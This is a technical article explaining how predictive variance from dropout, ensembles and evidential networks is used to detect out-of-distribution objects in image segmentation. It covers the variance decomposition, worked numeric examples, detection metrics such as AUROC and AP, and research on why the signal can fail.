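# Predictive variance as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs in image segmentation, and the use of auxiliary datasets to train and test it

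## How predictive variance is computed and how detection is scored

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a street scene, the classes might be road, pavement, car, person and sky; a chest CT scan may have only two, lung nodule and everything else. Neural networks do this well on images that resemble their training data, but they also assign a class to every pixel of images that don't, and the resulting map does not show which assignments are baseless.

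Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to find images, or regions of an image, of a kind that the training data did not represent. One long-standing approach uses predictive variance. An engineer runs several slightly different versions of the network on the same image and records how much their outputs differ at each pixel. Large differences should indicate unfamiliar material.

Such a signal is needed because of how the output layer assigns classes. For each pixel, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. These serve as class probabilities, and the pixel receives the class with the largest. Since the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1, none is left for "none of these". Much road-scene research uses networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with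 19 evaluation classes, so a mattress on the road is labeled as one of those 19, such as car, wall or road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, trace the problem to this closed list and give lost cargo, wildlife and debris as examples of what falls outside it. The largest probability can be high even for such objects. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of road images with unknown objects, note that these networks tend to be overconfident about things absent from their training data.

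Most people think of an out-of-distribution input as an unknown object in a familiar scene. In RoadObstacle21, one of the benchmark's two test sets, the obstacles on the road include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The scene around a stuffed toy may look like the training data, but none of the 19 labels is correct for the toy.

A domain shift changes how the classes look but not the classes themselves, as when snow covers a road. In a medical example from *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) trained a network to segment cell nuclei in tissue images from five medical centres and treated images from a sixth, which used a different recording protocol, as OOD. The nuclei in those images still belong to a class the network was trained on, so it may or may not segment them correctly.

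Some regions are hard to segment but familiar from training. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) shows street scenes in which uncertainty rises along object outlines and on objects far from the camera. A pixel that straddles kerb and road is ambiguous however many kerbs the training set contains, and flagging it as OOD is a mistake.

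Real test images mix these cases. RoadObstacle21 has toys on snowy roads, and Shoeb and colleagues describe its images as significantly shifted from Cityscapes, so a score on that set reflects how a detector handles both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar roads. Class boundaries can also be unclear. Chan and colleagues ask whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car. They added the obstacle track partly to avoid that question, since anything lying on the road counts as an obstacle.

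### Sampling several networks

A single trained network outputs one probability vector per pixel, which does not show how much the prediction would vary if training had gone differently. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution describes how plausible each setting is given the data, and the ideal prediction averages over this distribution. For a large network, this average cannot be computed exactly, so practitioners approximate it by sampling a few settings of the weights.

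Monte Carlo dropout draws multiple predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's units to zero at every step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Kendall and Gal leave it on and run the same image through the network T times. Each pass uses its own random mask, which produces a slightly different network. They interpret the masks as samples from an approximate posterior, and average the T softmax outputs to get the prediction. The method needs only one round of training, but how much the predictions vary depends partly on the chosen dropout rate.

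A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task, typically from different random starting weights. *Deep learning-enabled segmentation of ambiguous bioimages with deepflash2* (Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues, 2023) describes a microscopy tool that trains five networks, each on a different split of the data into training and validation sets, and weights them equally. The tool also runs each network on four rotated or flipped versions of the image, which gives 20 predictions per pixel. The variance of these predictions therefore depends on the networks' sensitivity to orientation as well as the differences between them.

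Either method produces T probability vectors for each pixel. This requires T passes through the network, and an ensemble also requires T rounds of training. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) say the repeated passes could be prohibitive for high-resolution images.

### The variance split

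For one pixel and one class, such as road, the T networks predict probabilities p₁ to p_T, with mean m. The true label is 1 if the pixel is road and 0 otherwise. A label that equals 1 with probability m has variance m(1 − m), which is the total predictive variance for the class. It is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when m is 0.5.

The total has two parts. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, obtain them from the law of total variance, but school algebra is enough. Let q be the mean of the squared probabilities, and add and subtract it:

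m(1 − m) = m − m² = (m − q) + (q − m²)

The first bracket is the mean of p − p², in other words the mean of p(1 − p). The second is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of p across the networks. So:

**m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p**

The first term averages the outcome variance p(1 − p) under each network. This much uncertainty would remain on average even if we knew which sampled network was right, so the term represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The second term is zero when all the networks give the same p and grows as their values spread apart. It represents epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about which model is right. More training data could reduce this uncertainty. The second term is the one that should flag OOD inputs.

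The split came to segmentation through medical imaging. Most early studies with Monte Carlo dropout reported the variance of the repeated predictions, according to *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis* (2020). Kwon and colleagues then decomposed this variance for classification in work on stroke lesions. The identity is exact only when the sum of squared deviations is divided by T, rather than by T − 1 as in many statistics packages. Griebel and colleagues mistakenly swap the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" under their version of the equation, as the derivation above shows.

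With more than two classes, the variance is split this way for each class. *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (Camarasa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes maps that keep the classes separate from maps that combine them into one value per pixel. Sale and colleagues combine the classes by summing over them. Griebel and colleagues average the total variance over the classes and multiply by four, so that the largest possible value in a two-class problem is 1. Because the total variance is the sum of both terms, this score alone cannot show how much each term contributes.

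Entropy is another way to measure these uncertainties. The entropy of a probability vector is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes and measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the networks' averaged probability vector. Like total variance, it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the mutual information, which is zero when the networks all agree and so serves as the epistemic term.

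### Three pixels, four networks

Suppose there are two classes, road and pavement, and four sampled networks. The table shows each network's probability for road at three pixels, and both sets of measures calculated from these probabilities.

| Pixel | Probability of road | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
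| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Pixel A could lie on the kerb, with all four networks assigning each of the two classes a probability of 0.5. The epistemic variance is then 0, but the entropy is at its maximum for two classes. A detector that thresholds predictive entropy would flag such pixels wherever there is a kerb.

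At pixel B, each network is nearly certain, but the networks contradict one another. Their average prediction is 0.5, as at A, so total variance and predictive entropy are the same for both pixels. (Under the deepflash2 formula, both score the maximum of 1.) Splitting the variance distinguishes them, because 0.2025 of B's total of 0.25 is epistemic, the pattern that marks a typical OOD pixel under this method.

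Pixel C shows a tree stump, but all four networks give road a probability of 0.98. This is a confident error, since the correct answer is neither road nor pavement, yet the value in every column is low. A correctly labelled stretch of tarmac could produce the same four probabilities, so no formula applied to them, including a better measure of disagreement, can distinguish the stump from the tarmac.

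Variance and mutual information rank the pixels in the table alike, as they usually do, but they are based on different penalties for wrong predictions. Sale and colleagues show that epistemic variance is the expected reduction in squared error from learning the true probability, whereas mutual information is the expected reduction in log-loss, which grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty. As a result, variance depends only on the spread of the probabilities, while mutual information also depends on where they lie. Two networks that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have an epistemic variance of 0.0025, and so do two that predict 0.89 and 0.99, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 bits for the second. Sale and colleagues consider variance's insensitivity to location an advantage. For a detector that is a matter of taste, since one might care more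 about a split between "probably" and "certainly" than about an equal split around 0.5.

The epistemic part of the variance is largest when half the networks output 0 and half output 1. It is only 1/12, about 0.083, when their outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, although that looks more like plain ignorance. Pixel B's value is more than twice as large as this.

In image classification, the choice between the two measures makes little practical difference. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and tested them on four pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, such as photographs of objects paired with house numbers. The two measures' scores never differed by more than 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is less evidence for segmentation, and it leans towards variance. *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*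 (Zepf, Wanna and colleagues, 2023) found that, on average, variance separated unfamiliar medical images from familiar ones better than mutual information did. It also found that measures of aleatoric uncertainty performed about as well as measures of epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty are much less distinct in trained networks than in theory.

### Evidence from a single pass

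Evidential deep learning estimates the spread of predicted probabilities without sampling any networks. In one pass, a single network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. This distribution describes how the T vectors might have varied if an ensemble had been used.

In the version that Brosch and colleagues apply to road scenes, the network sets negative logits to zero instead of applying softmax. The result is the evidence e, one non-negative number for each of the C classes. Each class has a parameter α = e + 1, and S is the sum of the α values. The expected probability of a class is α/S, and the uncertainty of the pixel is C/S.

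With the 19 Cityscapes classes, a pixel that produces no evidence has S = 19, a probability of 1/19 for every class, and an uncertainty of 1. If the network outputs 171 units of evidence, all for road, S rises to 190, the probability of road is 0.91, and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. If the same 171 units are split equally between road and pavement, each has a probability of about 0.46, but the uncertainty is still 0.1. C/S depends on the amount of evidence and not on whether it conflicts, so it separates a kerb from an unknown object roughly as epistemic variance does.

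Under a Dirichlet distribution, the probability of a class with expected probability m has a variance of exactly m(1 − m)/(S + 1). This variance is the epistemic part of m(1 − m), and the rest is aleatoric. Summed over the 19 classes, the epistemic variance is 0.047 for the pixel without evidence and 0.003 for the pixel with divided evidence. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same class-by-class split with a more flexible distribution related to the Dirichlet.

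The method takes less computing time than an ensemble, but its measure of uncertainty is less direct. We observe an ensemble's scatter by running the networks, whereas the evidence total is an output that the network learned to produce on its training images. Brosch and colleagues expect unknown objects to generate little evidence. A tree stump that yields 171 units of evidence for "road" would be another case like pixel C.

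### From pixel scores to an image score

A driving system can use the map of pixel scores directly, since it needs the obstacle's position. A hospital often wants a single answer per scan about whether a person should look at it, so the pixel scores have to be combined into one number. Guarino and colleagues report that the default is to average over all pixels.

Averaging variance over all pixels can hide a small unknown object. If object outlines cover 5% of an image with a variance of 0.05 per pixel, and all other pixels have zero variance, the image score is 0.0025. Adding an unknown object that covers 0.1% of the image, about the mean size of an obstacle in RoadObstacle21, raises the score by only 0.0002, even if the object's pixels have a high variance of 0.20. An ordinary image with 10% more outline pixels scores 0.00025 above the original image, so it would be ranked as more anomalous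 than the image with the unknown object.

These figures are invented, but the mechanism is well known in medical segmentation. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) explains that uncertainty is often high at object boundaries because of minor ambiguities in the annotation, and that larger objects have longer boundaries, so an image can receive a high average merely because it contains a large object. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) checked the effect of size on CT scans of lung nodules. With a dropout model, the summed uncertainty rose with the size of the segmented nodule, and dividing by that size removed the correlation.

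Separating out the aleatoric part does not remove the problem, though it should help because boundary ambiguity is aleatoric in principle. Sampled networks predict slightly different outlines, so a pixel that falls inside some outlines and outside others has high epistemic variance, like pixel B.

Several other remedies exist, and each has a weakness. Masking out a band around every predicted boundary, 4 pixels wide in the medical benchmark, and averaging the rest also removes any anomaly thinner than the band. Sliding a small window over the image and keeping the score of the most uncertain window suits a compact unknown object, but a single uncertain stretch of boundary can also produce the highest score. A third option is to average only the pixels above a fixed threshold, but Guarino and colleagues point out that this score can fall when uncertainty rises everywhere. For example, with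 a threshold of 0.10, one pixel at 0.20 and a thousand at 0.09 give a score of 0.20. Raising every pixel by 0.02 puts the thousand above the threshold and lowers the score to about 0.11. Averaging the top few per cent of pixels avoids this problem, but the result then changes when somebody crops away empty background.

Another option is to average the variance separately within each predicted class except the background, then combine the class averages. Griebel and colleagues do something similar, averaging over all pixels that their ensemble labels as foreground. Excluding the background removes the influence of empty space, but it also excludes any unknown structure that the networks label as background, however high its variance.

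Guarino and colleagues compared these strategies in ten scenarios, including tissue images, lung nodules, microscopic worms, crops and streets, using Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. The plain average performed close to random guessing in six of them. Class averages ranked near the top, as did the team's own method, which computes several scores for each image, models their joint distribution on familiar images, and flags images with an unusual combination of scores. The threshold average came last. No strategy was best in every scenario, and the plain average did very well at telling scans with highly malignant nodules from the rest. Malignant nodules are larger and predictions inside them are more uncertain, so the average's dependence on size, which makes it misleading elsewhere, improved its result on this task. This is a reason to be wary of a good result on a single dataset.

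The ranking also changes when the goal is to find badly segmented images, whether familiar or not, rather than OOD images. When the same researchers tested this, the threshold average became one of the better choices on some datasets, because the errors lay along uncertain boundaries.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each pixel or image a score and labels it OOD if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD pixels but also flags more ordinary ones by mistake. Three standard measures describe this trade-off.

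AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes detection performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate, the share of OOD pixels the detector flags, against the false positive rate, the share of in-distribution pixels it flags. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution pixel. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

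Average precision (AP), which some papers call AuPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are OOD, and recall is the true positive rate. Random guessing gives an AP roughly equal to the share of OOD pixels in the data, which may be very small.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the one that detects 95% of the OOD pixels, so lower is better.

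AUROC and FPR95 are computed from rates within each class, so they don't reflect how many pixels each class has. This matters a great deal when obstacles are small. Chan and colleagues report that 0.12% of all pixels in RoadObstacle21 belong to obstacles and 39.08% to the road around them; the rest lie off the road and are not scored. A million pixels would therefore include 1,200 obstacle pixels and 390,800 road pixels. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% would correctly flag 1,140 of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flag 3,908 road pixels, giving a precision of about 23%. Its AUROC would still be at least about 0.97, assuming a concave ROC curve. For this reason, Shoeb and colleagues prefer AP when OOD pixels are rare.

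AP changes with the dataset even when the detector stays the same. In RoadAnomaly21, the benchmark's other test set, unknown objects are often large and make up 13.83% of the pixels, while 82.17% count as ordinary. At the same rates as before, with 95% of unknown pixels caught and 1% of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, precision there is 94%. AP scores from the two sets are therefore not comparable.

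The same arithmetic applies to whole images. Guarino and colleagues tested on sets that were half familiar and half OOD. On such a set, a detector that catches 95% of unsuitable scans and flags 10% of good ones has a precision of 90%. If one scan in a hundred is unsuitable, the precision drops to about 9%, and the clinician reviews ten good scans for every bad one.

All pixel measures are also biased towards large objects. Anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so a single cow close to the camera can outweigh dozens of distant hazards. Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, meaning connected patches of OOD pixels, so that a small obstacle weighs as much as a large one. A true patch counts as found if its overlap with the detector's output, divided by their combined area, exceeds a threshold. They adjust this ratio so that one detection covering two neighbouring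 obstacles is not penalised. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on any real obstacle. They combine the counts into an F1 score, which falls with every missed patch and every false alarm, and average it over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

None of these measures provides a threshold for use on a real road. FPR95 uses a threshold computed from the labelled OOD pixels of the test set, and the benchmark's default procedure picks the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 against the true labels. Developers have no labels for the unknown objects a detector will meet in deployment, so they use substitute data. An auxiliary outlier set is data from outside the known classes that they add to training to stand in for unknown inputs, for instance objects cut from everyday photographs and pasted into street scenes. A surrogate test set is data that stands in for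 unknown inputs when they test the detector or set its threshold.

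## Why variance should rise on unfamiliar inputs, and where the argument fails

A threshold is useful only if unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. The usual reason for expecting this of epistemic variance is easiest to see with curves on a graph. Many smooth curves pass through the same ten points. They run close together near the points and drift apart elsewhere, so the spread between them is widest where there are no data. Sampled segmentation networks are supposed to behave like these curves. The argument has four premises:

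1. Many different networks fit the training data about equally well.
2. These networks disagree about inputs unlike the training data.
3. Dropout or a small ensemble samples enough of that disagreement to measure it.
4. The disagreement on OOD pixels exceeds the disagreement on familiar pixels that are hard to label.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, say that the conclusion is widely assumed but argue that Bayesian inference alone does not support it. Researchers have challenged all four premises, mostly with proofs, toy data and whole-image classification, so how far their objections apply to segmentation is partly a matter of judgement.

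### Do many networks fit the data?

Few people doubt the first premise for large networks. They have millions of weights, and training from different random starts gives different weights with similar accuracy. But the premise can fail in principle. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If g generates the data, a few observations rule out h. Only g is left, so there is no disagreement on any input, including inputs that look nothing like the data.

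More data reduces epistemic uncertainty by definition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty disappears even for unfamiliar inputs, although such inputs still exist. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a Bayesian linear layer on image features from a pretrained network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary single network.

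A linear layer on fixed features favours the objection, however, because enough examples determine its few weights, and the same weights then apply to every input. Training data can tightly constrain a more flexible network's predictions on street scenes and still leave them free to vary on other inputs. The experiment shows that more data can weaken variance as a signal of unfamiliar inputs. Whether it does so in a deep network depends on how that network extrapolates beyond its training data.

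### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

Many image networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a single ReLU classifier gives some class a probability close to 1 on inputs far enough from the data in almost any direction.

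For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it never comes back.

Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor α moves the image outwards along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some α it stays in one region. There, the logit of each class is sα + a, where the constants s and a depend on the class. As α grows, the logit with the largest slope s eventually exceeds the others by a margin that increases linearly with α. Softmax takes the exponential of the logits, so the probability of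 that class approaches 1.

Suppose road has a slope of 0.3 and pavement a slope of 0.1, with equal constants. The probability of road is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. It rises only because the network extends a straight line to images it has learned nothing about. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in the outer region, which Hein and colleagues consider very likely in any normally trained network.

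Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit in a real image, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore scaled up random noise images to find the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence.

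The same networks did better on natural images, which are closer than saturated noise to what a car's camera records. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, as it should, but it remained high.

### Why averaging several networks may not help

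Highly confident networks would still produce a large variance if they were confident of different classes. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that as one input feature grows without limit, each network's predictions converge to fixed values, so epistemic variance, predictive entropy and mutual information converge too. The result covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, as long as every logit responds to every feature in the outermost region.

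Far from the data, each network usually assigns effectively all the probability to one class, so the variance depends only on how many networks choose each class. With five networks and two classes, the epistemic variance can only be 0 (all five agree), 0.16 (four to one) or 0.24 (three to two). Moving further from the data does not change the split, so the variance stays fixed at a value that may be high or low. Whether a remote input is flagged therefore depends on which class each network's linear extrapolation happens to favor.

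Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Uncertainty was constant across large open areas for both dropout and an ordinary ensemble. The effect was weaker in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ, so greater diversity partly remedies the problem.

The theorem shows that detection isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't imply that detection will fail on any particular obstacle. The proof concerns input values that tend to infinity, whereas a tree stump in the road has ordinary pixel values in an unusual arrangement. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that detection may succeed locally.

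### Making the last layer Bayesian

In theory, correcting this overconfidence takes little computation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace a trained network's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on them. They prove that, with two classes, the confidence averaged over this distribution approaches a limit below 1 far from the data, even if only the last layer's weights are replaced.

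For a pixel whose logit has mean μ and variance v, they approximate the confidence by applying the two-class version of softmax, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to

**z = |μ| / √(1 + πv/8)**

Scaling the input by α multiplies the mean by α and the variance by α², if we ignore the constant terms. The numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, so z levels off. For example, a single network with a logit of 2 at α = 1 has a confidence of 0.88, which rises to nearly 1 at α = 10. The Bayesian version, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 at α = 1, starts at 0.84 and levels off at 0.96.

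In this example, confidence is capped but still higher far from the data than near it, whereas a detector needs it to be lower far away. Widening the Gaussian lowers the cap, but as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, it also lowers confidence on familiar images, which limits how far one can widen it. They support the extension to more than two classes with image-classification experiments but leave the theory open.

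Another weakness of sampling only the last layer is that every sampled layer receives the same features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. If a stump and a stretch of tarmac produce identical features, each sampled layer makes the same prediction for both, so the variance is also the same.

### Would exact Bayesian inference be enough?

D'Angelo and Henning studied problems small enough for exact inference. They found that, even without approximations, whether functions drawn from the posterior disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior. The prior describes how plausible each function is before any data arrive. In a neural network, the architecture and the initial distribution over the weights together determine the prior.

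They used Gaussian processes, in which the designer specifies the prior directly through a kernel. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, that strength depends only on the distance between the inputs. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the kernel's length scale is 1. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance d from it is 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, as the argument for variance requires.

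An infinitely wide ReLU network is also a Gaussian process, given a suitable distribution over its weights, but its prior variance changes across the input space, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between its kernel and the distance between inputs. On two-dimensional toy data, the exact posterior's uncertainty did not follow the location of the training points. Finite networks showed similar patterns of uncertainty when the researchers sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method.

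They also tried pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain familiar digit in one task had a much higher uncertainty score than the least uncertain picture of clothing in another visualisation. This comparison of extremes shows that a familiar input can score higher than an unfamiliar one, but not how often this happens.

A better prior might solve this problem. D'Angelo and Henning showed that networks with cosine activations come close to the RBF behaviour in low dimensions. They caution that the link between uncertainty and data density probably breaks down as the number of dimensions grows, and images have very many dimensions.

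A prior that helps detection can also make predictions worse. When data come from a repeating wave, a prior that favours periodic functions continues the wave with little uncertainty where there are no observations. In D'Angelo and Henning's test, this prior had about half the squared error of the RBF prior on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty did not show where the data ended.

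Road scenes involve a similar conflict. The designer wants all the networks to agree that a snow-covered road is still road, but to disagree about a mattress lying on it. Neither image resembles the training data, so encouraging disagreement on all unfamiliar inputs would also raise the variance on the snow, while strongly encouraging consistent predictions could keep the variance low on the mattress.

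### What the samples have in common

Even if plausible networks disagree about an unknown object, a small sample of them can miss the disagreement. If one plausible network in ten would not label a stump "road", there is a 59% chance that five independently drawn networks all label it "road". With thirty networks, the chance falls to 4%.

Dropout samples are far from independent, because they share one set of trained weights. At a dropout rate of 10%, two masks on average keep 81% of the units active in both passes and differ on only 18%. Running more passes gives a better estimate of how sensitive the trained network is to missing units, but it does not add a network that learned something else. Ulmer and Cinà cite earlier findings that methods of this kind tend to explore a single peak of the posterior, while ensembles often cover several.

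Separately trained networks have different weights, but they usually share an architecture and a training set, and they may start from the same pretrained weights. If distinguishing tarmac from wood never helped to label the training images, all the networks in an ensemble may ignore the difference. Some ensembles also vary the data, as deepflash2 does with its training splits, but each split still comes from the same collection of images.

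### Disagreement shrinks in large models

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger models disagreed less, although one would expect them to disagree more because additional weights provide more ways to fit the same data. They trained simple networks with two hidden layers on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, varying the layer width and the number of training images. They measured disagreement as mutual information, computed from ensembles of ten networks and from thirty dropout passes.

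For both methods, disagreement on the digits fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply for large networks trained on little data, where in theory it should peak. The paper calls this drop the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The large networks remained at least as accurate as the small ones, so the drop could not be detected from accuracy.

Detection varied with network size and the amount of training data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data, so a house number was more likely than not to get a lower uncertainty score than a familiar image. AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well. Developers of road-scene models usually aim for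 this combination, while medical teams often have a large network and few scans. But each scan contains many labelled pixels, so image counts from classification experiments do not carry over directly to segmentation.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. If we split a large collection of independent networks into groups of M and average the predictions within each group, the variance between the group averages is the variance between individual networks divided by M. If individual networks have an epistemic variance of 0.20, the averages of groups of twelve have a variance of only about 0.017. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but most of that disagreement is lost in the averaging.

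Kirsch tested this with 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he moved from single networks to averaging them in two groups of twelve, the mutual information between groups dropped sharply and AUROC for detecting house numbers fell slightly. Part of the drop in AUROC could be due to having fewer groups, since two averages give a noisier estimate of disagreement than 24 predictions do.

Kirsch also proposes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. If so, several wide networks would agree with each other for the same reason that explicit groups of networks do. To test this, he cut ten overlapping sub-networks out of one wide digit classifier and found that they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. He presents this as evidence consistent with the hypothesis, not as proof. His mathematics covers only explicit groups of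 networks, so the claim about single networks rests on experiments.

In another of his experiments, wider digit classifiers disagreed less on both digits and clothing, but AUROC improved slightly. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, which stays the same if variance shrinks by the same factor everywhere. Falling disagreement harms detection when it falls faster on unfamiliar inputs, as it evidently did in the hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found. Lower disagreement also makes a fixed threshold unreliable, because a value chosen for a small model may flag almost nothing in a large one.

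### Familiar pixels that are hard to label

To detect an unfamiliar object such as a stump, the networks' disagreement must be larger on it than on everything ordinary in the scene. Even when disagreement is measured well, this is difficult in segmentation because networks can also disagree about the edges of familiar objects. If a signpost is two pixels wide and half the networks place it one pixel further left than the other half do, the networks together label three pixel columns as post. They disagree on two of those columns, where the epistemic variance is close to its maximum of 0.25. The same shift on a car 100 pixels wide affects only two of 101 columns. Thin objects can therefore look unfamiliar across most of their width, however many of them the training set contains.

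Variance can also be high for classes that are known but rare. The train is one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but few of the training images contain one. Networks trained on these images may therefore differ in their predictions for trains, and more examples would reduce the variance. The variance then correctly measures epistemic uncertainty, but a detector that uses it to find unknown objects would raise a false alarm.

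Li and colleagues make this point more generally. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels to assign, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. In their example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given an image of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can label it with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal.

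The researchers found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, could have high uncertainty on familiar images and low uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and uncertainty was higher on these. It separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar to the networks, but the uncertainty scores for these pictures looked the same as those for ordinary images. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

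These figures come from scores based on a single network's output, such as the largest probability and the entropy, so they don't measure epistemic variance. D'Angelo and Henning give the natural defence that a score based on disagreement between networks can stay low on an ambiguous image, as with the kerb at pixel A. This answers the objection about photographs with several correct labels, if the networks agree on how to divide the probability. It doesn't answer the airplane objection, because several networks trained on cats and dogs can rely on the same misleading feature. Contested outlines and rare classes also remain problems, because disagreement is high there.

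### Measuring familiarity from the features

An alternative to using variance is to measure familiarity directly. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, a method that Mukhoti and colleagues introduced in 2021, fits a probability density to the feature vectors that a single trained network produces from the training data. A new input counts as unfamiliar if its features fall where the density is low. The method separately uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

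Suppose a network has a single feature, with values near 10 for road and near −10 for pavement, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary between the classes lies at 0. An object with a value of 30 is far on the road side, so networks that extrapolate linearly will all be very confident that it is road, and the variance of their predictions will be close to zero. But the object is 20 standard deviations from the typical road pixel, where the feature density is very low. Feature density can catch such an error even when every sampled network makes it.

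It fails if the object also has a value of 10. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't reward a network for preserving differences that don't affect its labels. Researchers call this feature collapse. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty counters it by constraining the architecture so that the features change smoothly with the input but remain sensitive to it. Such features are called distance-aware, because inputs that differ a lot should have features that are far apart.

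Researchers have applied this approach to segmentation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) extended the method to pixels, partly to avoid the computation that sampling requires. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) fitted densities to the 256 features that a network trained on Cityscapes produces for each pixel, and compared them with Monte Carlo dropout on Fishyscapes, a road benchmark with unknown objects. The precision-recall curves of the two methods had different shapes.

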